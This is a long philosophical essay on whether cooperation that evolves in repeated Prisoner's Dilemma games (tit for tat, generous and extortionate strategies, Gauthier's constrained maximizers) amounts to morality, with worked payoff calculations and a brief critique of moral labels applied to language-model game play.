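# Whether Strategic Cooperation Evolved in Games Counts as Morality

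## The claim that evolved reciprocity is proto-morality

Reciprocity is returning help for help and harm for harm. Since the 1970s, biologists have used it to explain why animals, including humans, sometimes help non-relatives. Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what other people choose, have shown with algebra and computer simulations that simple reciprocating rules can survive and spread even where everyone competes for the same rewards. Some biologists, philosophers and economists describe such reciprocity as the root of morality, or as proto-morality, meaning behaviour or feeling that is a forerunner or component of morality but not all of it.

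The idea that evolved reciprocity is proto-morality is attractive because morality seems hard to explain by natural selection. Helping others puts the helper at a disadvantage, so the habit ought to die out. Reciprocity explains much of why it survives, since helpers can benefit overall if they are helped in return later. But most people don't have that benefit in mind when they praise someone's character. Strategic cooperation is cooperation that occurs because, and only as far as, it benefits the cooperator, and the dispute is over whether it counts as morality at all.

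### The Prisoner's Dilemma, once and repeated

The usual model is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or to defect without knowing the other's choice. These are the points that go to the player whose move stands on the left:

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Defection is better either way, so two players who follow this reasoning, even without malice, end with 1 point each when they could have had 3. Mutual defection is also the game's only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies where neither player can gain by switching alone.

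If the same two players meet repeatedly, and each round is followed by another with probability w, they play 1/(1 − w) rounds on average. A strategy in this repeated game is a rule that fixes a player's move in every situation that can arise. The best-known strategy is tit for tat, in which a player cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move.

What is the best way to play against someone who uses tit for tat? Steady cooperation earns 3 points in every round that takes place, which adds up to 3 + 3w + 3w² + …, or 3/(1 − w). A constant defector earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later one, or 5 + w/(1 − w). Cooperation does at least as well when

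3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w),

and multiplying both sides by 1 − w turns this into 3 ≥ 5 − 4w, so w must be at least 1/2.

A player can also exploit tit-for-tat by alternating between defection and cooperation, starting with defection. Because tit-for-tat copies the other player's previous move, the alternator collects 5, then 0, then 5, then 0, for a total of 5/(1 − w²). Steady cooperation earns at least as much when 3(1 + w) ≥ 5, so w must be at least 2/3, which is a stricter condition than the one for deterring constant defection.

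A tit-for-tat player remembers only the opponent's last move, so the opponent faces only two situations: the tit-for-tat player is about to cooperate or about to defect. At least one best reply always makes the same choice in the same situation, so we only need to test cooperating throughout, defecting throughout and alternating between the two. Let w be the probability of another round. Once w reaches 2/3, which gives an average of three rounds, no strategy does better against tit for tat than always cooperating.

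The exact figures depend on the payoffs, but for the moral question it matters more that a threshold exists, because below it the same player, with the same aims, defects. If both players know which round will be the last, cooperation fails even earlier. Defection carries no penalty in the last round, so both defect there. Cooperating in the round before it then can't secure any later cooperation, so both defect in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

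### Stability and spread

Evolutionary game theory models a population of individuals who inherit or imitate strategies, rather than players who reason about which to choose. Strategies with higher payoffs leave more copies. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once it is common, a rare alternative cannot displace it. The biologist John Maynard Smith gave the standard test. The common strategy must get a higher payoff against itself than the alternative gets against it. If those payoffs are equal, the common strategy must get a higher payoff against the alternative than the alternative gets against itself.

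When w is above 2/3, tit for tat passes this test against constant defection and alternation. It only ties with unconditional cooperation, because players using either strategy always cooperate with each other and earn the same. Unconditional cooperators can therefore drift into the population, and if enough of them do, defectors can exploit them. Writers who call tit for tat stable usually mean the weaker condition that no rare alternative earns more than it does.

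Constant defection is stable too, and the replicator dynamics show what follows from that. This is a rule of population change under which strategies that earn more than the average become more common:

dx/dt = x(f − F)

Here x is the share of the population that uses a strategy, f is that strategy's average payoff, and F is the average payoff of everyone. If w = 0.9, a pair plays ten rounds on average. Two tit-for-tat players then earn 30 points each, and two defectors earn 10 each. When a tit-for-tat player meets a defector, the tit-for-tat player earns 9 and the defector earns 14. If individuals pair off at random, tit for tat averages 9 + 21x and defection averages 10 + 4x, where x is the share of tit for tat. The two are equal at x = 1/17, or about 6 per cent. Reciprocity takes over above that share and dies out below it. A lone reciprocator earns less than the defectors around it, so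 reciprocity needs some other way to get started. The political scientist Robert Axelrod and the biologist William D. Hamilton suggested in 1981 that the first reciprocators were relatives, or lived in small clusters and met each other more often than they would have by chance.

The formula works equally well for genes and for habits. Veit defends such models in *Modeling Morality* (2019) and points out that many of them allow both a biological and a cultural interpretation, and that many modellers prefer the cultural one because culture changes much faster.

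Everything so far concerns direct reciprocity, which is helping those who have helped you. Indirect reciprocity is helping those known to have helped others. In *The basis of morality*, Sigmund (2013) describes a simple model in which no two players ever meet twice. One player can give another a benefit b at a smaller cost c, and players refuse help to anyone they know to have refused it before. Cooperation can last if the chance of knowing the other player's record is greater than c/b. In the repeated game with the same costs and benefits, tit for tat holds out against constant defection when the chance of another round is at least c/b. Reputation can therefore sustain cooperation without repeated meetings, but players need a rule for deciding whose record counts as bad.

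### From Darwin to Alexander

The idea that reciprocity could give rise to morality is older than game theory. In *The Descent of Man*, first published in 1871, Darwin noted that natural selection within a tribe seemed to work against the virtues, since the bravest and most loyal members would often die without children. One of his answers was reciprocity. As foresight improved, people would learn that those who give aid commonly receive it, and from this "low motive" they might acquire a habit of helping, which would strengthen sympathy. He thought the love of praise and the dread of blame were a much more powerful stimulus. He added that a tribe with many brave and faithful members would defeat its neighbours.

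Reciprocity has a secondary role in Darwin's account of morality. Hale (2021), in *Charles Darwin, sexual selection and the evolution of other-regarding ethics*, warns against reading this passage as reciprocity theory a century early. Hale argues that Darwin traced moral feeling to the social instincts, above all the affection between parents and children, and deliberately opposed writers who derived it from self-interest. Darwin's text supports this interpretation. Even in the passage on the low motive, the habit of helping strengthens a sympathy that already exists. His general thesis is that any animal with marked social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect was nearly as developed as a human's, and he counts the parental and filial affections among those instincts.

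In a 1971 paper on what he called reciprocal altruism, Robert Trivers argued that selection can favour costly help to non-relatives where the two parties are likely to meet again and can withhold help from cheats. He also proposed that friendship, gratitude, guilt and indignation evolved to keep such exchanges going, which made his theory one about moral feeling as well as behaviour. According to Sigmund, Trivers made reciprocity the second pillar of the biology of altruism, alongside kin selection, the favouring of relatives who carry copies of the same genes. Axelrod and Hamilton then modelled reciprocity mathematically as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with tit for tat as the exemplary strategy. They applied their theory even to bacteria, because it requires so little of a player.

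The biologist Richard Alexander made the boldest version of the claim in *The Biology of Moral Systems* (1987), where he wrote that moral systems are systems of indirect reciprocity. He had already described the mechanism in *A Biological Interpretation of Moral Systems* (1985). A helps B, and B helps A in return. C, who has been watching, then helps B, expecting B to repay C too. If A hurts B, C may punish A for fear of being next. Observers like C reward generosity and enforce rules, but they also reward people who can appear more generous than they are and people who can persuade others to give more than is good for the givers.

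Alexander argued that people reciprocate because, over evolutionary time, those who did so gained more than they gave up, which makes reciprocity selfish in genetic terms. He also suspected that cooperation within groups had served competition between groups. If so, morality arose for reasons that people would now call immoral. His position was more careful than his slogan, however. Sigmund notes that by "moral systems" Alexander meant standards of conduct, which he distinguished from "morality", a notion he found much harder to define.

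The models establish a possible evolutionary route to morality, but nobody has yet shown that human ancestors took it. The philosopher Richard Joyce, in *Is human morality innate?*, argues that reciprocity and selection among individuals could explain an innate human morality without selection among groups. He grants that group selection may have played the larger part and that the evidence does not decide the matter.

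### Two words with two meanings each

Much of the disagreement comes from the word "morality". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* separates an empirical sense from a normative one. In the empirical sense, morality is a set of observable facts about human beings, such as that they judge one another, feel guilt and sympathy, and have intuitions about fairness. Scientists can look for the causes of these facts just as they look for the causes of language. In the normative sense, morality is how people ought to live. A complete survey of what every society believes would not answer whether morality in this sense requires large sacrifices for distant strangers. Alexander's thesis about moral systems is empirical, so a reader could accept all of it and still wonder whether to obey the moral system of their own society.

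"Altruism" also has two meanings. Biological altruism is behaviour that raises another's reproductive success and lowers one's own, whatever the motive. Psychological altruism is helping others because one cares about them for their own sake. A worker bee that dies stinging an intruder is a biological altruist whether or not it cares about the hive. A man who sits with a dying friend is a psychological altruist, even though the visit doesn't raise the friend's reproductive success.

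Even if kindness evolved because it benefited those who were kind, it doesn't follow that kind people are seeking that benefit. Parental love is a counterexample. Parents who loved their children left more descendants, which is why the feeling is common, but a parent caring for a sick child is not thinking about descendants. The same may hold for friendship. The philosopher Philip Kitcher, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that early human ancestors depended on coalitions in circumstances too complicated for strategic calculation, and that a fragile but real concern for others evolved under those conditions. If he is right, concern for others could have evolved because reciprocity was beneficial, even though those who felt it were not seeking a benefit.

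### What the claim may mean

With these distinctions in hand, "evolved reciprocity is proto-morality" turns out to be at least four claims.

The most modest version of the claim is about behaviour: evolved cooperators do what morality requires. They share, keep faith with partners, and pass up chances to exploit them. The models bear directly on this claim because they track how common each strategy is. Veit borrows two terms from the philosopher J. McKenzie Alexander (not the biologist of the same surname). An act conforms "thinly" to morality if it is the act morality calls for, and "thickly" if enough of the right beliefs, intentions and desires also lie behind it. Evolved reciprocity does well at thin conformity until it falls below the threshold, where another meeting is unlikely, nobody is watching, and the reciprocator no longer has a reason to cooperate. Reciprocators also don't help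 people who can never repay them. Most moral codes call for help in both cases.

A stronger claim is that evolved cooperators make moral judgements, regarding some acts as wrong and some people as deserving blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this capacity as central to morality and classes sympathy or altruism without it as only proto-morality. By that standard, a program that plays tit for tat merely copies the other player's last move when it defects in return, without condemning the defector. Indirect reciprocity comes closer because its players sort third parties into good and bad, and Sigmund regards this assessment of other people's conduct as the basis of moral judgement.

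O'Connor (2019), in *Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology*, has little interest in separating truly moral behaviour from animal behaviour with a moral character, because human moral psychology contains plenty of both. That is sensible when choosing what to explain, but less helpful for deciding what "proto-morality" means. If "proto" means forerunner, the term implies that reciprocity led to moral judgement, which is open to challenge. Some biologists and philosophers hold that the capacity for moral judgement is a by-product of general intelligence and reflection. O'Connor finds this untenable, partly because sociopaths reason and learn perfectly well and still fail to behave morally. Her evidence counts strongly against intelligence as the whole explanation, but it does not show that reciprocity is the missing part.

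The claim may instead be about motive. Someone acts from a moral motive when they do what is right because it is right, or for the sake of those affected, rather than for their own gain. The models can't show whether a creature has such a motive because, as O'Connor explains, selection acts on psychology only through behaviour. A model in which helpful behaviour evolves is therefore compatible with any inner cause that would produce that behaviour, including affection, fear of punishment and cold calculation. Finding out which of these motivates a particular creature requires studying it directly.

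Finally, the claim may be that what evolved cooperators do is right. This uses "morality" in the normative sense and does not follow from the other three claims. Darwin imagined people raised under the same conditions as hive-bees, among whom unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. These people would be sincerely following their consciences, but hardly anyone would conclude that the killing was right.

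Writers on ethics have made similar distinctions before. SHiPS's *The Evolution of Morality*, a resource for science teachers, distinguishes moral outcomes, moral motives and moral systems. The finer division is useful because the three standing objections to the claim have different targets.

One objection is that nothing is right merely because it evolved. Inferring that something is good or right from natural facts alone is an alleged error called the naturalistic fallacy. The objection applies to the claim about rightness, but not to the claims about behaviour, judgement and motive.

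Another objection is that evolution discredits the moral beliefs it produced. If people believe that favours deserve a return only because ancestors who believed it had more children, they would believe it whether or not it was true. This objection assumes that evolved cooperators make moral judgements, and disputes only whether those judgements count as knowledge.

The remaining objection, which is to the claim about motive, is that acting from self-interest is not acting from a moral motive, even when the act has good results. This objection succeeds against strategic cooperation almost by definition. Whether it succeeds against evolved cooperation depends on what motivates the cooperator now, which may be very different from the advantage that made the disposition common.

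## Tit for tat and its moral labels

Game theorists describe strategies as nice, forgiving, generous and even good. These words make it sound partly proven that evolved reciprocity is proto-morality. A reader who hears that "forgiving" programs do well may conclude that forgiveness does too. Most of this vocabulary comes from two computer tournaments that Robert Axelrod ran at the end of the 1970s.

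### Axelrod's tournaments

Axelrod (1980) describes the first tournament in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. He invited game theorists to submit programs that would play the repeated game, and received fourteen. Each played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random, with the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used above. Two programs would score 600 points each if they always cooperated with each other and 200 each if they never did. Tit for tat, submitted by the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, was the simplest entry and won with an average of 504 points.

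Axelrod then looked for what the high scorers had in common. The top eight programs were never the first to defect, at least until the last few rounds, and every program below them was. Axelrod (1984), in *The Evolution of Cooperation*, called programs that don't defect first "nice". The eight nice programs averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the rest averaged 401.

Axelrod informally defined forgiveness as a program's propensity to cooperate after the other player has defected. The lowest scorer among the nice programs was also the least forgiving, since a single defection by the other player made it defect for the rest of the game. Axelrod also used words of blame, calling one program "sneaky" because it played tit for tat but defected 10 per cent of the time after the other player had cooperated. When it played against tit for tat, its first such defection led the two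 programs to take turns retaliating. After its second, on move 25, both defected until the end. They finished with 241 and 236 points.

The second tournament drew 62 entries from six countries, and all the entrants had received an analysis of the first. Tit for tat won again. Axelrod attributed this to its being nice, retaliatory, forgiving and clear. A retaliatory program answers an unprovoked defection with an immediate defection. A clear one plays in a way that other players can recognise and adapt to.

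How much forgiveness helps depends on the other players' strategies. Tit for two tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered it. In the second, it came 24th, according to Discover's *Forgiveness Math*, because some of the new programs defected every other round and so never triggered its retaliation.

### Four probabilities

A strategy that looks back only one round needs a first move and four numbers, which are its probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome of that round. Akin (2012), in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, lists the outcomes as CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own move first. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then plays (1, 0, 1, 0). Most of Axelrod's words become conditions on these numbers:

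| Word | Meaning | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Nice | Never the first to defect | Cooperates in the first round, and again after CC with probability 1 |
| Retaliatory | Answers an unprovoked defection at once | Probability 0 after CD |
| Forgiving | Tends to cooperate after the other player has defected | In tit for tat, probability 1 after DC, once the other player has returned to cooperation |
| Clear | Other players can work out the rule | No condition on any single number |

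After DC, a round in which a player defected and its opponent cooperated, a tit-for-tat player cooperates with probability 1, whatever the reason for the defection. Cooperating again looks like forgiveness if the defection was a punishment, but more like making amends if it was a slip.

Akin goes further than Axelrod and defines a "good" strategy. It must be nice, and an opponent can average at least the payoff for mutual cooperation against it only if both players average exactly that payoff. The completely unforgiving strategy, (1, 0, 0, 0), meets this definition. If its opponent defects once after a round of mutual cooperation and then cooperates forever, the player with the "good" strategy defects in every later round and gets 5 points each time, while the opponent gets nothing.

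### The price of generosity

Tit for tat does badly when players make mistakes. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates in the next round, just as the first returns to cooperation, and they take turns defecting until one of them makes another mistake. That mistake is as likely to leave both defecting as to restore cooperation. When mistakes are rare, the players spend a quarter of a long game in each of the four outcomes, so each averages (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 points a round, a quarter less than steady cooperation earns. *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment* (Molander, 1985) showed that the damage is severe however rare the mistakes are, and that a player can repair it with some unconditional generosity without inviting exploitation.

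Generous tit for tat does this by cooperating after a defection with some probability g, which makes it (1, g, 1, g). If the game is so long that only the average score per round matters, and we ignore the rare mistakes, a partner who always defects gets 5 points with probability g and 1 point otherwise, an average of 1 + 4g. That is no better than the 3 points from steady cooperation as long as g is at most 1/2.

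A partner who alternates is harder to deter. When the alternator defects, the generous player is responding to a cooperative move and always cooperates, so the alternator gets 5. When the alternator cooperates, the generous player is responding to a defection and cooperates with probability g, so the alternator gets 3g on average. Alternating is no better than steady cooperation when

(5 + 3g)/2 ≤ 3,

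so g can be at most 1/3. No other reply does better than the best of these, and Akin's general theorem gives the same limit. At exactly 1/3 the alternator gains nothing, but the generous player's average drops to about 2.17, so a cautious player would stay slightly below it.

Karl Sigmund described this figure to Discover as the "optimal measure of forgiveness". The figure depends entirely on the payoffs. If exploiting a cooperator earns 4 points instead of 5, the limit rises to 2/3. If it earns 5.5, the limit falls to 1/6. People usually call someone generous for giving more than they have to, but this number is how often a player can forgive before a partner can profit from exploiting it.

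Generosity of this kind can evolve with help from a stricter strategy. Sigmund and Martin Nowak simulated a population with 100 strategies chosen at random, and constant defection kept taking over. When they made about 1 per cent of the starting population tit for tat, defectors still dominated for around 100 generations, but then ran out of players to exploit. Tit for tat spread, and generous tit for tat then replaced it. Sigmund compared the strict retaliators to a police force that makes cooperation possible and then dies out.

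### Extortion

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, added a stronger word of blame. They proved that a player can force a fixed relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the other player does. If x is the player's own average and y is the opponent's, an "extortionate" strategy enforces

x − 1 = χ(y − 1),

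where 1 is the payoff for mutual defection and χ, the extortion factor, is greater than 1. With χ = 3, the player gains three times as much above that baseline as the opponent does.

One strategy that achieves this is (11/13, 1/2, 7/26, 0). Against an opponent who always cooperates, it defects in 4 rounds out of 11, which gives the extortioner about 3.73 points a round and the opponent about 1.91. The opponent can't do better by defecting, because anything that lowers the extortioner's score lowers the opponent's too. When χ = 1 the two scores are equal, a case Press and Dyson call fair, and tit for tat is an example.

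Taken individually, each of the strategy's four numbers hardly looks villainous. After cooperating with a defector, this extortioner cooperates again half the time, which is more lenient than generous tit for tat. The unfairness is in the scores that the four numbers produce together. Ordinary extortion also involves a threat and somebody who could decide not to carry it out, whereas Press and Dyson point out that an extortionate player can leave the strategy running and go to lunch.

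People seem to resent extortionate strategies. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, matched participants with either an extortionate or a generous co-player. The extortioners outscored every human opponent but earned less than the generous co-players did, because people refused to cooperate fully with them even when refusing lowered their own earnings. This makes the label "extortionate" less arbitrary. It also shows that the concern for fairness lay with the human participants, who had a view about how they were being treated.

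*Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games* (2017) calls a related class of strategies "generous" and notes that they are also known as "compliers". With these strategies, both players may fall short of the payoff for mutual cooperation, and the player using the strategy falls further short than the opponent. Both names refer to the same mathematics, though only "generous" sounds like a virtue.

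### What the names add

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott warned his colleagues against "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who names a procedure UNDERSTAND may come to believe that it understands, so McDermott advised calling it G0034 and seeing whether anyone was still convinced. The same test can be applied to tit for tat by calling it (1, 0, 1, 0). Axelrod's finding is then that (1, 0, 1, 0) won two tournaments. This is an interesting fact about repeated games, but few people would conclude from it that a player had behaved morally.

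Names like "nice" and "forgiving" suggest a motive that the definitions leave out. Someone who forgives a wrong has usually given up resentment, and for a reason. A generous tit-for-tat player lets about a third of defections pass at random, whether they were accidental or deliberate. The names also suggest merit. Axelrod's examples of cooperation include two companies that keep their prices high, at their customers' expense, because each expects the other to, and both count as "nice" under his definition as long as neither cuts its price first.

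The philosopher Mary Midgley made a similar complaint in 1979 about Richard Dawkins's *The Selfish Gene*. She argued that genes cannot be selfish because they have no motives. Dawkins replied that biologists define selfishness by its effects on survival, and that he had stated this definition. Midgley answered that the everyday meaning kept returning. She was right about at least one sentence, in which Dawkins urged readers to teach generosity because "we are born selfish". That sentence describes people's characters, and Dawkins later asked readers to disregard it.

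The word "nice" raises a similar problem. In *The Ethics of Tit-for-Tat* (2001), Pigliucci writes that being conditionally nice won in every case, and concludes that science has something to say about optimal ethical rules. The tournaments showed which rules score well against particular opponents. The jump from high scores to ethics would be much easier to notice if the article had said "never the first to defect" instead of "nice".

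Moral labels such as "forgiving" can be defended as technical terms, like "charm" in "charm quark". The definitions are strict. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2024) describes extortionate strategies as an algebraically rigid class, and identifying one requires knowing all its probabilities. Axelrod was also careful when he explained how senators came to trade favours, saying there was no need to assume that they had become more honest or generous. This defence fully protects the mathematics, but it does not help to show that morality evolved, because if "forgiving" means only what the definition says, the success of forgiving strategies is not evidence about forgiveness.

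A bolder defence is that the moral labels describe a pattern also found in human forgiveness. Forgiveness keeps one injury from starting an endless feud, and without it the two accident-prone tit-for-tat players keep retaliating after a mistake. A mechanical pump can do the job of a heart, so perhaps a probability can do the job of forgiveness. This defence has some merit, and it explains why the names seem apt. But in ordinary life forgiveness and renewed cooperation often occur separately. People go back to working with colleagues they have not forgiven, and they forgive former spouses they would never live with again.

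### Truces in the trenches

Axelrod's best-known real-world case tests both defences. British and German soldiers often avoided killing each other on quiet stretches of the Western Front in the First World War. Drawing on the sociologist Tony Ashworth's study of soldiers' diaries and letters, Axelrod treats opposing battalions as players in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Weakening the enemy was useful at any given moment, but each side preferred mutual restraint to mutual punishment, and the same units faced each other for long periods.

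Some truces began at mealtimes or in bad weather. One soldier observed that it would be easy to shell the road full of German ration wagons, but that the Germans would then stop the British rations. Snipers showed their accuracy by firing at a cottage wall until they cut a hole in it, and departing battalions explained the arrangements to their replacements. The truces collapsed when commanders ordered raids on enemy trenches. Soldiers could fake a patrol or miss on purpose, but a raid had to produce prisoners or casualties.

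The strategic account explains a good deal here without mentioning anyone's feelings, including why truces were common in static trenches and why raids ended them. It gives less support to the idea that forgiveness is a functional pattern, because if forgiveness is whatever stops retaliation from continuing back and forth, bad aim would count as forgiveness. Soldiers often retaliated two or three times over, which is harsher than tit for tat. Axelrod suggests that these exchanges died down partly because the side that started them might choose not to escalate, and partly because many shots missed.

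The soldiers also had a sense of what they owed each other. One wrote that it was not considered "etiquette" to fire on German working parties. Axelrod also recounts an incident in which a salvo of shells interrupted a friendly encounter, and a German climbed onto his parapet to apologise, say he hoped nobody was hurt, and blame the Prussian artillery. Axelrod took this as moral regret, more than an attempt to prevent retaliation. A sceptic could reply that an apology is an effective way to prevent retaliation, and one anecdote can't settle the man's motives. But tit for tat doesn't take account of apologies, whether sincere or strategic, because it responds only to the other player's last move.

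Axelrod concluded that cooperation had led the two sides to care about each other's welfare, and that this changed their payoffs. Akin makes the same point about guilt. A player who feels guilty about exploiting a partner gains less from it, and with enough guilt the game stops being a Prisoner's Dilemma. Even if guilt only reduces that payoff from 5 to 4, the partner can safely forgive twice as often, by the calculation above.

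The theory can include moral feeling in the payoffs, but the moral labels apply to the strategies. Tit for tat is the same strategy, (1, 0, 1, 0), whether the players are fond of each other or afraid. The trench truces of the First World War are decent evidence that reciprocity can give rise to a sense of obligation. They also suggest that reciprocity and obligation are different, since Axelrod had to add obligation to a theory that already included reciprocity.

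### The same words for language models

Researchers now describe language models in these terms. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on simulated games between standard strategies such as tit for tat and constant defection. They then used the best classifier to judge which strategy each language model's play most resembled. They call this strategy a "behavioural intention", which they define as a rule for choosing the next move from past moves, and they state that the models' behaviour does not reflect genuine intentions.

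That stipulation is clear, but Huynh and colleagues don't keep to it. They describe their method as a way to find out why the models behave as they do and to interpret their motivations. A classifier that matches moves to strategies can't reveal motives any more than the evolutionary models can. The researchers did call the two moves Option A and Option B in the games, and they kept explicit moral language out of the prompts. McDermott wanted researchers to protect themselves from loaded labels in the same way.

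## Agents that keep agreements in Gauthier and Danielson

The Canadian philosopher David Gauthier thought game theory could show why it is rational to be moral, but he did not think tit for tat had much to do with morality. Peter Danielson, a philosopher who turned Gauthier's theory into computer programs, agreed on both points. Elder (1993), in an essay hostile to Danielson's work, explains that both men regarded tit for tat as morally neutral because it puts no limit on a player's self-interest. Gauthier and Danielson wanted a player who keeps an agreement even when doing so will bring no reward in later rounds. If that player also did better than selfish ones, strategic cooperation might be morality itself and not just a forerunner of it.

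In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier defends contractarianism, the view that moral rules are those that self-interested parties would agree to, or keep to, for mutual advantage. Margaret Moore quotes his claim that morality can be "generated as a rational constraint from the non-moral premises of rational choice". He assumes that agents take no interest in each other's welfare, because an argument that relied on kindness would not persuade anyone who lacked it.

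The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* recounts an example from David Hume that shows the difficulty. One farmer's corn is ripe today and her neighbour's will be ripe tomorrow, and each needs the other's help. If he helps her today, her harvest will be in by tomorrow, and she will have nothing to gain by helping him. He foresees this and doesn't help her, so both lose their harvests.

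Gauthier calls someone who always does whatever pays best a straightforward maximizer. Two such farmers won't help each other, however much both would gain. A constrained maximizer keeps agreements with others who are disposed to keep them, if the arrangement is fair, comes close to the best available for everyone, and is one she can expect to benefit from. She won't help a neighbour she expects to cheat. But if he has helped her, she helps him the next day, even though her own corn is already in. In a repeated game she would cooperate with another constrained maximizer even in a round that both knew to be the last.

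Stephen Darwall summarises the argument for becoming someone who keeps agreements. The theory that it is always rational to maximise one's own utility is in a way self-defeating, because people who follow it are likely to end up with less utility. They miss out on agreements that others would make only with someone they could rely on.

### When the disposition pays

This argument works only if people can tell who is disposed to keep agreements. Gauthier thought that people are "translucent", meaning that others can often see their dispositions but sometimes misjudge them. He then worked out how accurate these judgments have to be for the argument to work.

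Suppose that exploiting a cooperator is worth 1, joint cooperation 2/3, joint defection 1/3 and cooperating with a defector 0. Let x be the share of constrained maximizers in the population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other and cooperate with probability p. When a straightforward maximizer meets a constrained one, he deceives and exploits her with probability q. Otherwise, both defect.

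Everyone therefore starts from 1/3. A constrained maximizer gains another 1/3 when she meets and recognises one of her own kind, and loses her 1/3 when someone exploits her. Her expected payoff is

1/3 + xp/3 − (1 − x)q/3.

A straightforward maximizer gains an extra 2/3 whenever he finds a victim, so he can expect

1/3 + 2xq/3.

The first is larger when xp − (1 − x)q > 2xq, which simplifies to

p/q > 1 + 1/x.

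If half the population is constrained, constrained maximizers do better than straightforward ones only when mutual recognition (p) is more than three times as likely as deception and exploitation (q). With p = 0.6 and q = 0.1, constrained maximizers average about 0.42 and straightforward maximizers 0.37. If q rises to 0.3, the constrained average falls to 0.38 and the straightforward average rises to 0.43. The required ratio is 2 when everyone else is constrained, which is the case Elder works through, and 11 when only a tenth of the population is.

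Solving the same condition for x gives a threshold. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.1, the disposition is advantageous only if more than a fifth of the population already has it. Constrained maximizers therefore have the same difficulty spreading from small numbers as tit for tat has among defectors.

Under this condition, whether a person has reason to become constrained also depends on how well he deceives others. A swindler who looks honest has a high q, so he may have no reason to become constrained, while a clumsy liar has a good reason to. If the people around the swindler become easier to fool, his reason to deal honestly with them gets weaker still. Gullible people therefore get less protection from swindlers, although most people would say they need more.

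The formula leaves out the case in which a constrained maximizer recognises another without being recognised in return, and so cooperates while the other defects. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, improves the argument by allowing for this accidental exploitation, but still finds it defective as an account of strategic choice. He argues that it may apply only to a single rational actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers. A lone newcomer can treat x as fixed, but if everyone is choosing a disposition at once, x depends on what the others choose, and each of them faces the same problem. This is a serious problem for Gauthier, who wanted to show what rational people would choose. It matters less for evolutionary models, in which all the players are rule-followers.

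### After the corn is in

Suppose the condition holds and the first farmer becomes a constrained maximizer because doing so benefits her. Her neighbour sees this, helps her and goes home. Is it still rational for her to help him the next day, and would she be acting from self-interest if she did?

Gauthier argued that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that is rational to have. *Two Gauthiers?* (MacIntosh 1989) quotes his description of an agent who "chooses, on utility maximizing grounds, not to make further choices on those grounds". Gauthier denied that such an agent, a constrained maximizer, is really a straightforward maximizer, because she may have to do things that leave her worse off than if she had never joined the arrangement.

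That is a good reply to the charge that a disposition chosen for gain makes every later act selfish. A doctor who went into medicine for the salary may still get up at night because a patient is ill. People's reasons for making a commitment can differ from their reasons for honouring it, just as the motive behind an evolved feeling can differ from the advantage that made the feeling common. But the reply shows only that the farmer's motive need not be gain, and leaves open what her motive is.

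MacIntosh argues that the disposition can work in only two ways, and that each lacks something Gauthier wanted. It may be a mechanism, such as a compulsion induced by hypnosis, that makes the farmer help regardless of what she prefers at the time. Then she is constrained, but she is not acting voluntarily or, by the usual standard, rationally. Or she may have acquired a new preference for cooperating with people who share that preference. With the payoffs above, satisfying it would have to be worth more to her than the 1/3 she could gain by cheating. She then helps willingly and rationally, but she is not constrained, because she now wants to help more than she wants to cheat.

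MacIntosh thinks the second interpretation fits Gauthier's project better. It is also the better candidate for morality, because a person who wants to deal fairly with fair people is closer to having a moral motive than one who can't help doing it. Gauthier expected societies to cultivate guilt about cheating, though he didn't want his argument to depend on it. But the farmer could want to deal fairly with fair people without caring whether her neighbour goes hungry.

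Elder objects to the whole approach. He doubts that prudential considerations are ethical, and suggests that the virtues are part of a good life, not a means to it. The example of the doctor doesn't answer this objection, because the objection concerns the justification and not the motive. If someone asks why the farmer should become a person who returns help, Gauthier answers that she will gain by it. In that answer, her neighbour's corn matters only because he wouldn't otherwise have helped with hers.

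Gauthier's claim about rationality is harder to defend than his claim about motive. MacIntosh points out that the reasoning that led the farmer to adopt the disposition also supports dropping it, if she can, once her neighbour has done his share. Gauthier could answer that only a permanent disposition would have won the neighbour's trust. MacIntosh accepts that this gives her a reason to want a disposition she can't escape, but he argues that it doesn't make her later act rational, because a person can have good reasons for causing herself to behave irrationally. The economist Ken Binmore, who developed a rival contractarianism, avoided the problem by relying only on agreements that are equilibria, meaning that nobody gains by being the only one to break them.

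Gauthier later revised his argument in *Achieving Pareto-Optimality* (2013), where he argued that rational interaction should be judged by whether its outcome is optimal, meaning that nobody could do better without someone else doing worse. Rational agents therefore carry out their part of an agreed outcome instead of looking for the best reply to what others do. On this view, the farmer who returns the help is being rational and needs no special disposition to override her reasoning. But a straightforward maximizer doesn't accept that standard of rationality. The original argument was meant to start from premises the maximizer already held, but he would have to give up the most important of them to accept this one.

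### Danielson's programs

Danielson wrote his agents as programs, which largely avoided the question of whether to keep a disposition. A program can't abandon its disposition after its opponent has moved unless someone wrote it to do so. In *Artificial Morality* (1992), he built what he called moral robots and entered them in tournaments against amoral competitors to find out which kinds of player do well. Evolutionary models test the same thing.

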